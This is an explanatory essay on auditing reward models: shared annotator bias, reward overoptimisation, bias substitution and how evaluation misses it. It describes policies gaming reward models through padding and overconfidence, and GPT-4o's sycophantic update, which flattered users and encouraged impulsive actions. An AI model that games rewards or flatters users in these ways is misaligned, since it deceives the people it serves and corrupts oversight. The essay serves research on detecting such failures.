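Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 1,000 sets of results, each with 500 patients and five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth, a laboratory culture, made independent errors. When the researchers analysed the results with a model that assumed all five tests made independent errors, its 95% intervals for the culture's specificity (the share of healthy patients the test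 correctly clears) contained the true value only 8% of the time.

The model underestimated the specificity of the culture, the one test that did not share the others' errors. When all four blood tests missed an infection that the culture detected, the model probably treated the patient as healthy and the culture's result as a false positive. An expert who disagrees with four annotators because they share a bias could look unreliable in the same way.

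A model that allowed for the blood tests missing the same cases raised the 8% to 97%. But Keddie and colleagues knew which tests shared errors, and had specified that the culture did not. With preference labels, the developer would need to know which annotator is free of the bias, which amounts to already having an independent reference. When the team analysed real tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, two models that allowed for dependence between tests, but under different assumptions, gave estimates of one test's specificity that differed by 9 percentage points.

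Treating the culture as a perfect reference was even worse than assuming independence. The intervals for the specificity of the culture and of the blood tests never contained the true values. Corrections that use the reference's known error rates can also fail. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulated two of them. One recovered the new test's accuracy when its errors were independent of the reference's. Both failed when the errors were correlated, unless the correlation was close to zero.

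### When the reference may share the bias

All the audits above assume that the new labels are independent. If they are not, a useful correction can look harmful. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted an AI judge for its preference for long answers. This helped on LLMBar, where people's labels did not favour length. On Nectar, where the reference rankings came from GPT-4, the judge found 52% of the top two answers after the adjustment, down from 58%. The longer answers may have been better, or GPT-4 may have shared the judge's bias.

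One response is to use two references. To keep a reference's own mistakes from counting as the model's, Afrin and Shihab subtract each reference's score from the reward model's score, multiply the two differences and average the products. With errors centred on zero, this gives

Var(model) + Cov(reference 1, reference 2) − Cov(model, reference 1) − Cov(model, reference 2)

where each term refers to errors. If all three sets of errors are unrelated, the covariances vanish and only the model's error variance remains. Suppose that variance is 1.0 and each reference has an error variance of 0.5. Squaring the differences from a single reference would give 1.5, while the pair gives the correct 1.0. But if all three share a length bias that makes each covariance 0.3, the result is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.7, which makes the model look better than it is.

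The method also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to use it to set an upper limit on a reward model's errors on mathematics problems, with exact answers and a second reward model as the two references. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, compared with a typical estimated variance of 0.017, so the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that a precise limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

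Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far each reference shares the judges' bias instead of assuming that it doesn't. The method needs at least two judges and two references, all of which score the same answers. The developer calculates how their scores vary together:

- K is the covariance between two judges.
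- M₁ and M₂ are the covariances between the judges' average and each reference.
- P is the covariance between the two references.

The variance of true quality is then

Q = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

The variance of the judges' shared error is C = K − Q, and its covariance with the errors of reference k is Bₖ = Mₖ − Q. The correlation between the judges' shared error and the errors of reference k is Bₖ / √(C(Vₖ − Q)), where Vₖ is the total variance of that reference's scores.

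For example, suppose K = 1.8, M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.4, P = 1.1, and both references have variance 1.5. Then Q = 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, C = 0.8, B₁ = 0.2 and B₂ = 0.4. The references' errors correlate with the judges' shared error at about 0.32 and 0.63, so neither reference is independent.

The earlier proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared bias does not rule out the formula, because the formula relies on strong assumptions. Every judge must respond equally to quality and share a single error to the same degree, and all remaining errors must be independent. The formula fails when a reference has the judges' shared error at full strength, because the denominator is then zero. If a second bias affects every judge and reference equally, the formula counts it as quality. It would therefore miss a preference for long answers that a developer's experts and annotators all held to the same degree.

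If all the scores are on a rating scale such as 1 to 5, no number of references is enough to recover the correlations. The same should hold for preference labels, which have only two values.

The assumptions imply that every pair of judges should have the same covariance. Sunkavalli checks this by measuring how much the covariances differ and comparing the result with what chance would produce. Both real panels failed the check. For three people who rated 431 stories, the measure was 0.589, against a limit of 0.247. For six AI judges from different companies, which marked answers to 499 mathematics and science questions, it was 0.175, against a limit of 0.064.

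To test what happens if a developer ignores the warning, Sunkavalli built three artificial references for the AI judges, with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The formula estimated these correlations as 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. It made the clean reference, with a correlation of 0, look badly biased, and 1.03 is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. No real panel has passed the check, so the method has so far worked only in simulations.

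### What an audit report should state

An audit report should say who supplied the new labels, what the labellers could see and which guidelines they followed, so that readers can judge whether the labels are independent. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows how much the choice of labeller matters. Three AI models reviewed a sample of labels from the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 191 of them wrong. At least two models rejected 118, and all three rejected only 38. Any two models agreed on just 60% to 68% of the pairs, mainly because they differed in how readily they marked a label wrong.

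The report should also say how the developer selected the pairs. In the same study, Gemini rejected 18.4% of the labels on randomly chosen pairs but 31.5% on pairs that an automatic search had flagged as suspicious. The higher figure is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole dataset. A developer can deliberately audit more pairs of a rare kind, but must then weight each pair to correct for its higher chance of selection.

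Every estimate needs an interval and an explanation of what the interval covers. The 64% to 76% interval for the length rule accounts for sampling error, but not for bias in the independent labels. Fiedler advises naming the correction method, stating whether models share a correction, and weakening the conclusion when the judge performs poorly, instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

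Finally, the report should break down the results by any feature that might cause a bias. An audit of 200 random pairs from the example would on average give these results:

| Pairs in the audit | Number | Length rule is right | Annotators are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Shorter answer is better | 60 | 0 | 20 |

The annotators are wrong on 67% (about ±12 points) of the pairs where the shorter answer is better, and on none of the others. The overall accuracy of 70% would not reveal this pattern. Developers should choose which features to test before they see the labels, because testing 20 irrelevant features at the usual 95% level will turn up about one apparent bias by chance.

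## What correct labels on fixed answer pairs still miss

An audit with independent labels measures how often a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers correctly. But those answers were written before the policy was trained, and training changes what the policy writes. The reward model then has to score answers that may be longer, more confident or more flattering than any in the test set, and it may be much less accurate on them. Even if every test label were correct, the audit would not detect any such loss of accuracy. To detect it, developers would have to test the reward model on answers from the trained policy.

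### How training can magnify a small bias

Suppose annotators make no random errors but slightly favor length, as if every extra 100 words added 0.1 points of quality. In each test pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and the difference in quality follows a bell curve centered at zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The bias changes the annotators' choice only when the longer answer is worse by less than 0.1 points, which happens in about 4% of pairs. A reward model that has learned their preferences exactly, including the bias, scores 100% on their labels and about 96% on correct ones.

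A developer who saw the 96% would probably use this reward model. Suppose the policy then learns to add 2,000 words of padding to every answer, and each 100 words of padding lowers quality by 0.05 points. Every answer becomes 1 point worse, but the length bonus adds 2 points, so its score rises by 1.

| What the developer tests | With the annotators' labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model, on the fixed pairs | 100% accurate | 96% accurate |
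| The policy, comparing padded answers with the originals | Padded answers always win | Padded answers always lose |

Only checking the new answers against correct labels reveals the damage. Correct labels on the fixed pairs can't reveal it because none of those answers has 2,000 words of padding. Annotators who judge the new answers miss it because they like the padding.

In this example the error came from the annotators, but training would magnify a reward model's own exaggerations in the same way.

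### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising but its real quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of human labels, which would have cost too much to collect at every stage of training. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

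To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. For best-of-N, it depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-N closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly it fades. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-4 would gain 0.67 points, best-of-1,400 would gain 1.25, and best-of-60,000 only 1.16. The team fitted the formula to data with N up to 1,000 and used it to predict the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula d(α − β log d) fitted better.

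Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs were about equally robust to optimisation. Held-out tests can therefore be informative when the labels have no errors.

Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, both following bell curves. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

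Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, that is 0.8 points. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Since it did fall, the proxies' errors must have had some other pattern, such as growing larger among the answers that optimisation favoured.

The gold model's labels are correct by definition in this experiment, so mislabelling cannot explain the fall either. Using a model in place of human judges therefore helps separate the effect of new answers from labelling errors. But the gold model had learned from InstructGPT's annotators. If they shared a preference for length, its scores would also rise with length, and part of the early gain might not be a real improvement. The experiment also cannot show when people would have noticed the answers getting worse.

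### More data and other training methods

A newer study examines how much further a developer can optimise with more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and made up to 300,000 comparisons. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

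√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation.

The achievable gain grows slowly with more data because it depends on log M. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%. The gold model supplied every label in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, so even this modest benefit assumes labels without shared bias. More comparisons from biased annotators would also make the policy better at satisfying their bias.

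Methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

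Gao's team varied the size of the proxies and their data. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked more directly whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how good a policy it will produce. (This is a different team from the one that studied whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.) Wen and Lou's team trained ten reward models on the same data after randomly flipping different shares of the labels. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings.

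For each pairing, they optimised one policy against the gold model and another against the proxy, then calculated what share of the possible improvement in gold score the second policy achieved. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

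These reward models differed only because of random label noise. A bias in one direction gives the policy a consistent error to exploit, so accuracy may predict less when reward models differ in their biases.

The choice of test answers also mattered. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs that combined a top-ranked answer with a middling one. PPO moves policies towards highly ranked answers, so a reward model needs to be accurate on those. Using answers from the policy's starting model did not consistently help. It lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. These answers may have helped so little because they differ from the trained policy's answers.

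### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary among the answers a policy is likely to write. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the likely ones, the training algorithm gets almost no signal about which of them to make more common.

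Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is. The minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold.

They tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also built one that ranked every pair perfectly but with small gaps. The table shows four of the six:

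| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in ground-truth score correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) but negatively with accuracy on the dataset's answers (−0.51). The negative correlation is partly due to the perfectly accurate model, which was deliberately made slow, and Razin and colleagues do not present it as a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at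 0.94.

A reward model with low variance slows training, whereas an inaccurate one can cause overoptimisation by leading the policy in the wrong direction. In longer runs with the imperfect models, the ground-truth score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore still matters, and for best-of-N a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the ranking of the answers affects which one is chosen.

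The team also tried four public reward models on several policies, and no single one was best for all of them. The least accurate model had the highest variance, and its score rose the most, without a matching rise in the ground truth. A public ranking cannot fully account for how the best reward model depends on the policy, because it gives each reward model the same score whichever policy the developer plans to train.

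### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*RewardBench 2* reports two tests of how well its scores predict results. In the best-of-N test, 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. The test did not change the policy, and choosing from 16 answers is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 1.8.

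The team also trained policies with 17 of the reward models using PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of its abilities.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Weak and matched to the policy | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Not matched to the policy | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

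A low benchmark score predicted poor results. But among the nine strong, matched reward models, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points with no clear effect on the policy. The best policy came from the reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine.

"Matched" means that the reward model started from the same model family as the policy and was trained on prompts similar to those used for PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, started from a different model. It gave the best result of the 17 reward models in best-of-N, but the policy trained against it with PPO averaged 54.5, barely above its score before PPO.

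The scores may range only from 59.5 to 60.7 because the nine reward models were equally good for training, or because this policy could not improve much further with these prompts. A policy trained on the same kind of preference data with DPO reached 60.3. The team reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so the scores would not show whether a policy later deteriorated. The results are therefore little evidence of which reward models are safest to optimise against for longer.

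*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of individual users' preferences. It predicted policy results better than two earlier benchmarks, but its rank correlations with those results were only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

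Some reward models write an explanation before choosing an answer, and their explanations may offer a clue that accuracy does not. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two such models with almost identical scores on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

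The team trained the same policy with Qwen3-14B and, separately, with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but scores on tests of general ability improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

They then checked the explanations behind the correct choices. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The better answer is more sympathetic, but the reward model chooses it for its bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an explanation that missed the main reason the answer was better, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on choices like these could learn to add lists rather than respond with more sympathy.

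Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's later performance (0.22 to 0.38). The share of pairs with both a correct choice and a sound explanation correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). However, the comparison involved few reward models, and a written explanation may not be the real cause of a choice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them, so this measure would miss any bias that Gemini shared with the reward models.

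### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds a length bias may try to remove it, for example by subtracting points for every extra word. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy may then exploit a different bias, and that tests on fixed answers cannot rule this out.

For example, suppose a reward model adds up points for accuracy, confidence and length, and the developer removes the points for length. The table shows two starting policies, each of which can write two answers to a question:

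| Policy | Answer | Accuracy | Confidence | Length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | Wrong and long | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | Correct and full of caveats | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | Wrong and assertive | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Before the change to the reward model, training would have pushed policy A towards its wrong answer and policy B towards its correct one. After the change, training would do the opposite, so the change helps policy A and harms policy B. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result whichever policy the developer trains next.

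Lamparth and colleagues' theorem makes this precise. They construct a case with one reward model, one correction for a bias, one test set and one true measure of quality, but four possible starting policies. Training then leads to four different outcomes:

- Quality improves and no other bias grows.
- Quality improves, but another bias grows.
- Quality does not improve, and another bias grows. They call this bias substitution.
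- Quality falls without any other bias growing, because the correction went too far.

No score computed from the test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the test data are identical in all four cases. This applies to accuracy, correlation with length, and breakdowns by style like those in RM-Bench.

The theorem covers only attempts to remove a single bias, not reward model accuracy in general. It proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Even so, a developer can't rule them out by improving the labels or adding more pairs, as long as the test set stays separate from the policy's own answers.

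A companion theorem shows that the developer can identify which of the four outcomes occurred by also comparing answers from two policies, one trained with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. The developer must measure how average quality and each unwanted feature change between the two, which requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the features to watch. A bias missing from the list could still grow unnoticed.

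### The length penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues also produced bias substitution in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a recent Skywork reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

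| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

On the last measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate and more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

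Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy can shorten its answers by dropping caveats. Reward models also tend to favour confident answers. The experiment's results are consistent with this explanation, but they do not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from misplaced confidence and how much from the pressure to be brief. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

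Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. The team also measured whether the model gave in when a user disagreed and found no significant change, so the penalty did not strengthen every other bias.

A separate analysis covered 14,375 answers from eight models to users describing personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the user at fault. Answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length could therefore favour sycophancy in some settings, though it did not in this experiment.

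### Published corrections under optimisation

The team also re-examined published methods, including Huang and colleagues' length correction, which had raised RewardBench accuracy by about 3 points on average. When the team pooled the answers to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

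But best-of-N chooses between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original correlation with length. On school mathematics problems, the preference was for longer answers. The pooled figure had hidden these opposite errors. For one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

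Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of bias removal, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve found that the trained policy improved but did not check the other features that might have changed. The team recommends testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, on at least two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting any resulting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

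### When the same annotators judge the policy

Testing the trained policy covers the new answers it produces, but someone still has to judge them. If developers ask the original annotators, or others with the same bias, the evaluation will repeat the bias in the labels. In the padding example, annotators who preferred every padded answer would favour padding again. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) points out that developers often use human approval both to train a reward model and to evaluate the resulting policy, so the errors at the two stages are correlated.

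Approval may therefore rise after training because the answers improved or because the policy learned to produce what the judges overvalue. The judges' bias is a greater risk in training than in a test on fixed pairs, because training pushes the policy toward answers that exploit it.

AI judges create the same difficulty. In Lai and colleagues' study, the best policy's average score across eight tests rose from 53.9 to 61.7. On the five tests with checkable answers, which cover mathematics, science, programming and exact instructions, the average fell from 57.8 to 57.0. On the three that use AI judges to assess conversation and general requests, it rose from 47.4 to 69.5. The training prompts came from ordinary chatbot use, so real improvement in conversation is plausible. But if the AI judges shared a bias with the reward model, some of the 22-point gain could come from that bias, and we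 cannot tell how much from the scores alone.

Developers can reduce the ambiguity with an independent gold signal, such as TriviaQA's answer key in the length penalty experiment. For open-ended answers, they can use experts and later outcomes. They need to sample the answers after training, and again after any further training.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

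OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

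OpenAI had tested the trained model in several ways, rather than relying only on a reward model's held-out accuracy. The offline tests, which used prepared datasets to assess abilities such as mathematics, programming and chat, generally looked good. But none of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, so the model could pass them while becoming more sycophantic.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the company had just added the same kind of feedback to training. If users tend to reward flattery, that preference would affect both the training and the test. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was, but the test results were weak evidence that the new reward signal was sound.

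The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. During hands-on testing, some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed these few subjective impressions against favourable offline tests and user feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

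OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try new models before release and give direct feedback. It acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that some problems would appear only in ordinary use.
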